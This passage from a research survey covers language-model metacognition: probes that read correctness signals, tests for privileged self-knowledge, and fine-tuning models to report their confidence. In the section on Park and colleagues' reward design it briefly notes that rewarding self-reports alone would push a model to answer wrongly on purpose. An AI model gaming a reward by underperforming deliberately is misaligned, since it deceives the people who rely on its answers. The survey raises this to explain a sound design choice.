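In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) explain this by concluding that models represent several independent kinds of correctness. They fitted directions to finished answers in five small models, using about fifty questions for each kind of task. The directions for science exam questions, biology questions and questions that invite popular misconceptions were mostly close to perpendicular. Their conclusion may be too strong, because noise in directions estimated from so few examples also makes them look unrelated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science direction raised accuracy at picking biology answers by 20 percentage points, while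 the direction fitted to biology questions did not raise it at all. Armstrong and colleagues attribute that failure to the small, noisy biology set, and the same noise could account for much of the near-right angle between the two directions.

Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions, although the prompt pressed them for an answer in a fixed format. These questions had the lowest probe scores, lower than those the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction captures confidence. But they counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they fitted the probe, so they may have partly fitted it to that reply.

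Judging from individual cases, the probe's score seems to follow how well known a person is, which usually goes with getting the birth year right. Among Mistral 7B's correct answers about birth years, those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. One of its highest-scoring wrong answers put A. A. Milne's birth in 1892 instead of 1882.

### Length, difficulty and visible text

A probe can predict correctness from something much simpler than the state of the model's knowledge, such as the length of the task description, because longer descriptions tend to go with harder tasks. Di Cicco (2026) tested for this in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote programs for 444 tasks. A probe on one layer's activations at the last token of each task predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, whether the program would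 pass its tests. Length alone gave 0.657. When Di Cicco estimated how each of the layer's 2,560 activations varied with length and subtracted that part, the probe still reached 0.842.

Length is only one sign of difficulty. The tasks were graded easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco did not control for the grade. Suppose a model passes 80% of easy tasks, 35% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its overall pass rate would be 40%, the same as Qwen3-4B's actual rate, and a probe that detected only the grade would have an AUROC of 0.85. The result for code is therefore good evidence that activations predict success, but weak evidence that they contain anything beyond the difficulty of the task.

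*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did more to rule out such explanations. It used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times, so a probe can read the same layer at four stages of the computation. At layer 8, a probe that ranked finished answers put one of the best answers first 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% by chance.

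The main experiment used logic puzzles in which the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown, given some facts and rules. In earlier versions of the study, the probe read the model's reasoning up to the line that gave its final answer. Kirin later found that 56% of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded any answer that had already stated a conclusion. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the token probabilities.

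Most of that advantage disappeared on a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, where Kirin combined the token probabilities with facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof.

| Predictor | AUROC across questions | Right answer scored higher, same question |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 52% |
| Probe | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both together | 0.734 | 69% |

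Across questions, adding the probe raised AUROC by 0.053 (95% confidence interval −0.006 to 0.109). The right-hand column compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot help tell them apart. The probe clearly did better on this comparison, although the test had only 73 pairs. The percentage in this column is W, which determines how much accuracy a system can gain by choosing between two attempts.

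But the words in the same 48 tokens also carried this information. A simple classifier given only those words picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. Both the classifier and the probe seem to have relied largely on how soon the reasoning would reach an answer. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer usually came sooner than the right one. The probe was correct in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came sooner and in 52% of the others. The same comparison was inconclusive on maths problems and on a closely related model.

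### What an outside observer can predict

Privileged knowledge is information about a model's correctness that is in its internal states and that an outside observer cannot recover from the question. To look for it, researchers compare predictions of correctness from a probe of those states with predictions made without access to them. If a reader who sees only the text can predict correctness as well as the probe, the model may have no privileged knowledge.

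Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found no advantage for models predicting their own correctness. They fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the predictors saw both the question and the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Qwen is better at judging answers because it answers more of the exam correctly itself (83.5%, compared with Llama's 78.3%).

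To remove that benefit, Xiao and colleagues also hid the answers. The two models then predicted about equally well, with accuracies of 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen. Always predicting that Llama would be right would also have been about 78% accurate, so both models might have learned almost nothing about which questions Llama would miss.

Another of their comparisons is more persuasive. Qwen3-8B predicted its own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867 after training on the records of eight models, including its own, and 0.835 after training on its own record alone. The broader training also supplied more examples, so the comparison does not isolate the value of other models' records. But if Qwen3-8B had relied mainly on private information about itself, examples from seven other models should not have helped much. Xiao and colleagues conclude that predicting correctness is a general skill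 learned from past results.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that comparisons of this kind can hide privileged knowledge. They used probes instead of fine-tuning, and studied three models of similar size (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B). Taking each model in turn as the target, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the target's own activations, and the others used the activations of the other two models as they read the same questions.

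Across all the questions, the target model's own probe had no consistent advantage over probes trained on other models' activations. But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. A probe that detected from Gemma's activations only whether Gemma would succeed would therefore also be correct about Llama on about 80% of factual questions. It could match Llama's own probe without any information specific to Llama.

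Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes, without refitting them, only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The two models' results are exact opposites on these questions, so a refitted probe could have learned to predict whether Gemma was right and reverse the answer.

On these questions, the target's own probe did better for all three models on all three factual datasets. Ashuach and colleagues report an advantage of about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe's AUROC and a perfect score. The raw difference in AUROC was much smaller. The table gives their results for TriviaQA with a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, added to the outside models. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

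| Target | Advantage in AUROC | Share of remaining distance | Best outside probe, about | Own probe, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.034 | 6.8% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 3.5% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 3.4% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

These figures are averages over layers. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, reaching 0.081 for Gemma at the best layer. But a model's own activations were barely better than guessing on the questions where privileged knowledge would matter most. On mathematics, the target's own probe had no advantage at any depth, and on one set of school problems the outside probes were usually better. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of a maths problem lies in its structure, which any model can read, whereas recall depends on what a particular model has stored.

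Selecting questions on which the models disagree handicaps the outside probes in particular, a weakness that the authors only partly address. They point out that if these questions were just harder, both kinds of probe should suffer equally, yet the outside probes suffered more. But any information about Gemma's own success that a probe picks up helped it predict Llama's success on the 80% of questions where the models agreed, and misleads it on every question where they disagree. An outside probe can therefore fall below chance while the target's own probe stays close to chance, as the figures for Llama suggest.

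A model that never answers questions cannot mislead a probe in this way. Ashuach and colleagues included one that only turns text into numerical summaries. Over all the factual questions, probes on the target models' own internal states did slightly better than probes on those summaries. This is consistent with the targets having a small amount of privileged knowledge, but the summaries may simply describe the questions less well.

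The disagreement test shows that each model's activations are more closely related to its own successes than to another model's, but it cannot show how much a better outside predictor would miss. To measure that, researchers could give a probe the activations of several outside models, then add the target model's own activations and see how much the probe's predictions improve over all the questions.

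### Recognising a name

Ashuach and colleagues also tested how much of the signal comes from the names in a question. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses…", and fitted new probes to the target's activations on this text. On the three factual sets, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' advantage over guessing, even though the text no longer contained the full question.

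Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features in Gemma 2 that distinguish names the model knows about from names it doesn't. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. For players, films, cities and songs, they called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on unknown names, such as an invented player called Wilson Brown and a song called "Turquoise Submarine".

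When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the smallest model, the model refused almost every question about unfamiliar names. Strengthening this feature could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature had a weaker effect in the other direction. In one case, the model made up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had previously declined to answer.

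Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. The same features controlled refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing signal to a new behaviour. If this is common, a model may be able to learn to report its confidence without developing new self-knowledge.

A language model's recognition of a name resembles cue familiarity in people, who feel surer that they know an answer when the words of the question are familiar. Both judgments are based on the question rather than the missing fact. But making a cue familiar raised people's confidence without improving their recall, whereas the model's features also affect retrieval. Language models use attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced attention from later tokens to the name, including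 in the parts of the model that look up facts about it. Adjusting this feature to improve a model's caution might therefore also change its answers.

### Familiar names and false facts

A model can recognise a name and still get the fact wrong, and in those cases familiarity is a poor guide to correctness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in training text. This association leads a model to the right answer if it is asked where Obama studied, but to a wrong one if it is asked where he was born.

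Cheang and colleagues asked two open models 12,293 factual questions about named subjects. To test whether an answer depended on the name, they blocked attention from the name to later tokens and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average change for right answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that something the model had learned about the name drove it. They classed all other errors as unassociated.

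For LLaMA-3-8B, a probe on the last token separated right answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. Using the answer's probability instead gave AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.49, respectively. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, true or not.

Part of this similarity comes from the method, which defines associated errors by a feature they share with right answers. But the similarity also appears in measures that do not depend on attention from the name, such as the strength of the activations on the name itself. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above guessing, so associated errors and right answers do not look exactly the same inside the model.

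Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall but 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, which people are likely to ask about more often. A probe tested mostly on obscure names will therefore seem more reliable than it is in ordinary use. Koriat's misleading questions had a similar effect on people, whose feeling of knowing was just as strong when what came to mind was wrong.

This result is compatible with Ashuach and colleagues' result. A model's activations can contain private information about whether it is recalling something, but little or none about whether what it recalls is true. On factual questions, a model that recalls an answer is usually right, so a probe that detects only recall will still predict correctness fairly well.

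### From a readable signal to a used one

A correctness signal that a probe can read counts as metacognitive access only if the model itself uses it, and models often seem not to. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that a probe on Llama 3.1 8B predicted whether the model's TriviaQA answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.804, while the model's stated confidence reached 0.502, no better than guessing.

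The experiments of Ferrando and colleagues are the best evidence that a model uses this signal, because changing the features strongly affected whether Gemma refused to answer. But when they asked Gemma directly whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the features shifted its reply only slightly.

Software outside the model can use a probe without any such connection. In Kirin's study, a system that accepted only the 70% of answers with the highest probe scores was right on 92.6% of them, compared with 88.4% when it selected answers by features such as length and token probability. Armstrong and colleagues used their directions to choose among the options on a science exam, which raised Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 41% to 61%. When they used the same method to choose among a model's five free-form answers, accuracy fell slightly,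 from 36.0% to 35.3%, although perfect selection would have given 46.7%.

Kirin also tried to make Ouro produce better answers by pushing its activations in directions associated with success. None of the seven ways of choosing the direction consistently improved accuracy. The tests were small and used directions from older probes, so a better method might still work. But a probe can detect any feature that correlates with correct answers, and changing a feature that only correlates with them need not improve accuracy.

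Training may be able to connect a model's internal states to its decision to answer or refuse. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LaMA to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its correct answers to others. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, 28% of those that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. If these rates held across their whole set of questions, the share of the model's answers that were correct would rise from 29% to 51%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly would fall from 29% to 20%.

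## Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Researchers can try to connect a model's internal states to its reports by asking it many questions, marking the answers, and training it to predict the marks. In an influential early attempt, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone.

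One example suggests that the models had learned more than which topics they were good at. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, a model with 52 billion weights estimated its chance of answering correctly at 18%. The estimate rose to 78%, without further training, when the researchers placed a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. A model that had only memorised its success rate on questions about rodeos would have given the same estimate both times. But an outside observer who saw the article would also have become more confident that the model would answer correctly, so the example does not show that the model had privileged knowledge of itself.

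Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) argue for training models to predict their own accuracy in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) applied a calibration method by Kapoor and colleagues to three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, using general-knowledge questions.

| Model size (weights) | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
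|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 80.4% → 7.8% | 0.67 → 0.70 | 42.9% → 41.8% |
| 3 billion | 73.3% → 2.1% | 0.60 → 0.64 | 35.7% → 37.0% |
| 7 billion | 61.0% → 3.7% | 0.68 → 0.71 | 50.4% → 51.8% |

Calibration improved greatly and discrimination only a little, much as in people who receive feedback on their confidence. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. The starting values of expected calibration error (ECE) look too high. The largest model started with an ECE of 61%, but it was right half the time, so even complete confidence in every answer would have given an ECE of only about 50%. ECE and accuracy may therefore come from different sets of answers, and the size of the calibration improvement is uncertain.

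### Predicting the accuracy of an unchanged model

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained copies of ten open models solely to predict how well the originals would answer multiple-choice questions. They added small sets of adjustable weights to each copy, together with a linear probe that turned the last layer's activations into a number between 0 and 1. The copies could no longer answer questions, but the training could not affect the originals' answers because it left those models unchanged.

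The researchers trained a copy of each model to predict, for each question, the probability that the original gave to the right option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with this probability. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics kept out of the training data.

The researchers measured confidence differently for these two figures. Before training, the models wrote a percentage as text. After training, the researchers read the number from the probe. They could not use the probe for both because an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers. But they could have fitted a probe to the original models' activations without changing the models, which would have shown how much of the difference came from the change of method. Much of it may have. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted a probe to an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, the probe predicted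 correctness well, while the model's stated confidence was no better than guessing.

### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

The more important finding concerns what the trained copies had learned to predict. To investigate this, Yax and colleagues compared the copies' confidence with the originals' output consistency as well as with their accuracy. For a question with M options, they define

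output consistency = 1 − H(p) / log(M)

where p is the set of probabilities that the original model gives to the options, and H(p) is their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. The result is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model puts all its probability on a single option. The formula does not refer to the right answer. The table gives some invented cases with four options, of which A is right.

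| Probability of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the first three cases, accuracy and consistency fall together. Only the last case, a confident mistake, separates them clearly.

On many medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose the same wrong option, so its accuracy was far below the 25% expected from guessing. A copy trained to predict its accuracy never predicted less than 25% on these questions. The copy's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the original's output consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

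The difference might have come from the subject or from how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The medical test covered whole fields missing from the training data, such as ophthalmology. The arithmetic test covered multiplication by a single digit, and the training data included multiplication by larger numbers and single-digit addition and subtraction.

The researchers used five datasets: four-option and ten-option versions of an academic exam and an arithmetic test, and one set of medical questions. They trained copies of the model on each dataset and tested them on all five. For each test, they took the correlation between trained confidence and accuracy, then subtracted the correlation between trained confidence and output consistency. A positive difference means that confidence followed accuracy more closely than it followed consistency.

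| Training questions | Test questions | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic or medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | All five datasets | −0.13 |

Copies trained on arithmetic gave confidence that tracked accuracy only when they were also tested on arithmetic. Copies trained on other subjects gave confidence that tracked consistency even on arithmetic, so arithmetic is not inherently easier to judge. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer the trained confidence was to consistency, with a correlation of 0.49.

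The copies also learned to follow consistency first. After enough repetition of the academic and medical training questions, they came to follow accuracy almost perfectly on those questions, but they still followed consistency on new topics.

The last layer feeds directly into the output probabilities, so a probe there might just be reading consistency from the answer the model was about to give. The researchers therefore repeated the training with a probe halfway through the network. Its correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but it tracked consistency as well as before. The ability to track accuracy on arithmetic largely disappeared, which suggests that it depends on the later layers.

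Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking a first-person form of metacognition because the model reads a property of its own state, which it can do for any question. They call accuracy tracking third-person because the model learns from its record on similar questions, as an outside observer could. Xiao and colleagues had also concluded that predicting correctness relies heavily on past results.

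On this reading, trained confidence shows the least metacognitive access where it is most accurate. On unfamiliar questions, the model uses information about itself, but this information cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Koriat's self-consistency model makes the same prediction for people. For multiple-choice questions, anyone who can see the original model's probabilities could calculate its output consistency without any training.

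The study shows that training can improve a model's predictions of correctness without changing its answers, but the design guaranteed that the answers would stay the same because one copy of the model answered and another predicted correctness. The study does not show whether one set of weights can learn to predict its own accuracy and still answer as well as before.

### Answering and judging with the same weights

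Park and colleagues trained a single model both to answer questions and to say whether it knew the answers. They put each question to the model in two separate conversations. In one, the model answered the question, and in the other it said only "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it knew the answer. The reward depended on both replies.

| Answer | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 |
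| Wrong | 0 | 1 |

The reward gives the model one point for a right answer and one point for a "yes" or "no" self-report that correctly states whether the answer is right. Rewarding only the self-report would encourage the model to answer wrongly on purpose and say "no". With both points, a model with probability p of being right scores 2p on average if it says "yes" and 1 if it says "no", so it should say "yes" whenever p is above one half. But the point for a right answer encourages accuracy only when the model says "yes", because a model that says "no" gets one point whether it is right or wrong.

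The researchers used an evolution strategy, which improves a model by trial and error. In each of 750 rounds, they made 32 copies of the model and added a little random noise to all the weights of each copy. They tested the copies on 256 questions, then moved the original's weights towards the noise that had earned above-average rewards and away from the rest:

new weights = old weights + α × (1/32) × Σ (standardised reward of copy i × noise of copy i)

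Here α sets the step size. The method can reward a copy for how two separate replies fit together, without tracing how each weight contributed to either reply.

To measure discrimination, they used type-2 d′. It applies the d′ formula to the self-report:

type-2 d′ = z(share of right answers with "yes") − z(share of wrong answers with "yes")

A value of 0 means that "yes" is equally common for right and wrong answers. Unlike the ratio meta-d′/d′, this measure does not correct for how well the model does the task. The table gives results on new questions from TriviaQA, the dataset also used for training.

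| Model | Type-2 d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 → 0.93 | 42.9% → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 → 1.02 | 35.7% → 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 → 0.94 | 50.4% → 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.90 → 0.95 | 69.0% → 76.2% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.21 → 0.88 | 46.8% → 59.1% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 → 0.92 | 46.5% → 55.6% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 → 0.89 | 53.7% → 55.6% |

Discrimination rose in every model, but accuracy also rose in six of the seven, by 2 to 16 percentage points, so the training did not improve self-knowledge alone. The models probably did not learn many new facts, because accuracy also rose on questions from other collections. Before training, the 3B version of Qwen2.5 was less accurate than the 1.5B version, so it may have known answers that it failed to give in the required form.

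The smallest model provides the best evidence that greater accuracy did not cause the improvement in discrimination, because it became much better at recognising its errors even though it made slightly more of them. Calculated from the published totals, the share of its right answers that it marked "yes" stayed at 58%, while the share of its wrong answers that it marked "yes" fell from 50% to 23%.

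The model's accuracy fell by only one percentage point on TriviaQA, which could be chance in a single test. But it also fell, by up to 2.3 points, on three other collections of factual questions, on a science exam, and on questions in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. These drops were small but too consistent to dismiss. They fit the reward, which does not encourage correct answers where the model says "no".

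### How much of the gain was new information

Part of the increase in type-2 d′ came from better use of information already in the model's output. Park and colleagues also computed a finer measure of confidence from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". In the smallest model, this measure had an AUROC of 0.67 before training and 0.75 afterwards. If the confidence scores follow normal curves of equal spread, these correspond to d′ values of about 0.63 and 0.96. The yes-or-no replies had a d′ of only 0.20 before training, so they did not reflect most of the available signal. Training mainly made the replies reflect more of this signal, but it also improved the signal itself.

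The improvement extended to a form of self-report that the researchers had not trained. They told the models to answer each question or say "I don't know", and counted a reply as correct self-assessment if the model answered correctly or declined a question it had got wrong in the earlier test. For the 3B model, this score rose from 60% to 78%, which would not have happened if the model had learned only when to output "yes".

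Park and colleagues then tested whether the models were merely recognising familiar names. They taught the smallest model the answers to half the questions in FictionalQA, a collection about invented events, which raised its accuracy on the collection from 1% to 52%. They then trained its self-reports only on ordinary trivia. On the invented facts, type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65 and accuracy stayed at 51%.

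This shows that the trained self-reports also work for recently learned facts, even though the model had never practised judging whether it knew them. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the model judges by how familiar a question is. The model studied half the questions and then answered about half of the full set correctly, which suggests that it was right mostly on the ones it had studied. If so, it could have told most of its right answers from its wrong ones just by recognising those questions. A stricter test would make both sets of questions equally familiar but teach the answers to only one set.

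### A small set of weights

To see which changes mattered, Park and colleagues ranked the weight changes in the smallest model by size and applied only the largest to the original model. The largest 10% raised type-2 d′ from 0.20 to 0.75, about three quarters of the full gain, and the largest 40% produced the full gain. The smallest 60%, applied alone, had almost no effect. The results for the 3B and 7B models were similar.

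The researchers suggest that the model may contain a specialised subnetwork for metacognition. If so, developers might be able to train it separately without changing the model's answers. But large changes would matter most even without such a subnetwork. The evolution strategy builds its changes from normally distributed random noise centred on zero, and in any such distribution the largest 10% of values by magnitude account for 44% of the sum of squares. The important changes were also spread fairly evenly through the model. The researchers reported the effect of the selected changes on self-reports but not on accuracy, so the test does not show that self-reports and accuracy depend on different weights.

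### The same goal with other training methods

Comparisons with other training methods give cleaner evidence that discrimination and accuracy can change independently. When Park and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, type-2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.70 in the 1.5B model and from 0.29 to 0.87 in the 3B model, while accuracy fell by 0.05 and 0.66 percentage points, respectively. The evolution strategy improved discrimination more, but it also raised the 3B model's accuracy by 16 points. The GRPO results show that discrimination can improve greatly with almost no change in accuracy on the same kind of question.

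When the researchers used GRPO on the model that had just learned the invented facts, its accuracy on those facts fell to nearly zero before its self-reports improved measurably. The model retained the facts when trained with the evolution strategy. Training in self-assessment can therefore erase recent knowledge without changing performance on ordinary trivia, so a test of trivia alone would not detect the loss.

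Two simpler approaches did worse. Fine-tuning the 1.5B model to give the right "yes" or "no" raised type-2 d′ to 0.40 but cut accuracy from 42.9% to 38.8%. The other approach, R-Tuning, teaches a model to decline questions it cannot answer. On a version of the 1.5B model without chat training, R-Tuning did very well by its own measure but cut accuracy from 43% to 21%. Although the model learned when to refuse, its type-2 d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, which means it now said "yes" more often for wrong answers than for right ones.

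Training for accuracy alone did little to improve the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When only right answers were rewarded, the evolution strategy raised the 1.5B model's accuracy to 44.2% and its type-2 d′ to just 0.24. Accuracy rose only slightly, so the test is limited, but the result suggests that the large gains in discrimination came from rewarding the self-reports.

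### Transfer between kinds of confidence judgment

If training improves a model's general ability to judge its own answers, the improvement should appear however the model expresses its confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) tested this in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, using GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. In one task, the model answered a question and stated its confidence as a number. In the other, it chose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

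The training examples came from the models' own behaviour. The researchers asked each question several times, typically ten, and recorded the most common answer and the share of attempts that gave it. They then checked how often answers with that share were right. For example, if answers that appeared in eight out of ten attempts were right 60% of the time, the model learned to give such an answer with a confidence of about 0.60. For the comparison task, it learned to choose the question on which its attempts agreed more.

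The researchers obtained stated confidence the same way before and after training, which avoids the problem with comparing 0.04 and 0.73. On new questions from the three training datasets, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.17 on average (from 0.53 to 0.76 on school maths problems, for example) and its ECE fell by 0.57. Accuracy changed by only one percentage point, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

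This is strong evidence that a model can learn to state its confidence more informatively without becoming more accurate. The stable accuracy is also a result of the design, because the researchers trained the model on the answers it already gave most often, whether right or wrong, which reinforced its existing behaviour. We don't know from this study what would happen to accuracy without that reinforcement.

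The gains on new subjects depended on the training task. The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence after training on different tasks.

| Test questions | No training | Stated confidence | Comparison | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training a model either to compare questions or to state its confidence did not improve its performance on the other task, and confidence training slightly worsened comparisons on one measure. Training on both tasks worked best for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama, training on both improved stated confidence but led to worse comparisons than training on comparisons alone.

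Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two routines instead of one shared sense of uncertainty. The results fit this, but both routines could still use the same internal signal. A model trained only to choose between questions may have learned to use that signal when choosing but not when writing numbers. So the failure to transfer shows a limit on what the training taught, but it does not show what information the model contains.

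Another of their experiments separates the causes of better discrimination and better calibration. They trained GPT-4.1-mini to report the raw share of attempts that agreed, without adjusting it for how often such answers were right. Discrimination improved as much as before, but ECE was 0.27 higher because the model's answers agreed more often than they were right. The data on correctness had therefore improved only calibration. The model had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones by learning how consistent its answers were, much as the copies trained by Yax and colleagues did on unfamiliar questions.

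On the questions about common misconceptions, training on stated confidence also improved discrimination (AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73) but worsened calibration (ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18). The link between consistency and accuracy that the model had learned from other subjects probably did not hold for questions designed to attract popular wrong answers.

### From decisions to reports

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Delegate Game, in which the model must either answer a question itself or leave it to someone else. The training transferred to the model's numerical confidence, which afterwards matched its uncertainty between the answer options more closely, even though the only training labels were "answer" and "delegate".

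Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, designed the game to discourage models from judging a question by superficial signs of difficulty, an advantage over asking them to state their confidence as a number. In most of the models he tested, decisions in the game were more closely related to the spread of the model's answer probabilities than stated confidence was, after he controlled for these signs. A model's decisions may therefore reflect its uncertainty better than its stated confidence does.

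The Llama study and the work by Steyvers and colleagues need not conflict. Deciding whether to answer a question and stating a numerical confidence both require an estimate of accuracy on that question, while choosing between two questions requires only a ranking. Training a model to decide whether to answer may help it state its confidence, because it has already learned to judge one question at a time.

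The Llama study also examined activations and found that the pretrained model already contained a weak signal of its own uncertainty. After training, this signal was easier to read from the activations behind the model's confidence reports. The directions for confidence reports and answer certainty were aligned. Miao and Ungar had found almost no alignment between the directions for stated confidence and accuracy. Both findings could be correct, because a model can be certain of a wrong answer.

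When the researchers changed the activations along the relevant directions, confidence reports shifted but accuracy stayed largely the same. This supports a partial separation between the two within a single model, which Yax and colleagues could not test because they used separate copies. The result does not show that such a change would make the reports better at identifying errors, nor does it rule out a small effect on answers. The study measured self-knowledge mainly against the model's uncertainty between options, so a model could score well and still fail to recognize mistakes it made confidently.

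### Training a model to report its own consistency

Some researchers train models to report how consistent their answers are. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call a report faithful if the stated confidence matches how much the model's repeated answers agree. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time and states 100% confidence, its report is perfectly faithful.

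They began with GRPO and a reward that combined faithfulness, accuracy, calibration against the facts and correct formatting. Their addition, which they call RLMF, also asks the model to predict how faithful its confidence reports are. If F is the share of sentences with a faithful report and F̂ is the model's prediction of that share, its self-judgment score is

Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

For answers with above-average faithfulness, the method multiplies the part of the training signal that comes from faithfulness by 1 + Z. If the model predicts 0.8 and the true share is 0.5, Z is 0.91 and the multiplier is 1.91. A perfect prediction gives a multiplier of 2. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so a model cannot benefit from correctly predicting that its reports are bad.

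The researchers trained models on 2,000 general-knowledge questions and tested them on ten datasets. In the table, faithfulness ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The Brier score compares accuracy with the agreement between repeated answers, not with stated confidence.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
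| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

RLMF made both models' reports more faithful than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Llama's accuracy rose almost as much without RLMF, so RLMF was not the reason for the gain. Ordinary reinforcement learning also gave Llama a better Brier score, which means that the RLMF-trained Llama had more faithful reports but internal confidence that matched the facts less well. A model can evidently learn to describe its internal state better without that state becoming a better indicator of what is true.

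The multiplier also gives faithfulness more weight relative to the other rewards, so this comparison alone does not show how much the self-judgments contributed.

The effect on Qwen's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of training questions. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues normally chose the questions for which a model had rated its own faithfulness highest and lowest. When they chose 2,000 at random instead, Qwen's faithfulness still rose, from 0.54 to 0.76, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 23%, even though the reward included accuracy. Llama's accuracy reached 41% with either set.

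## What training for correct answers does to confidence

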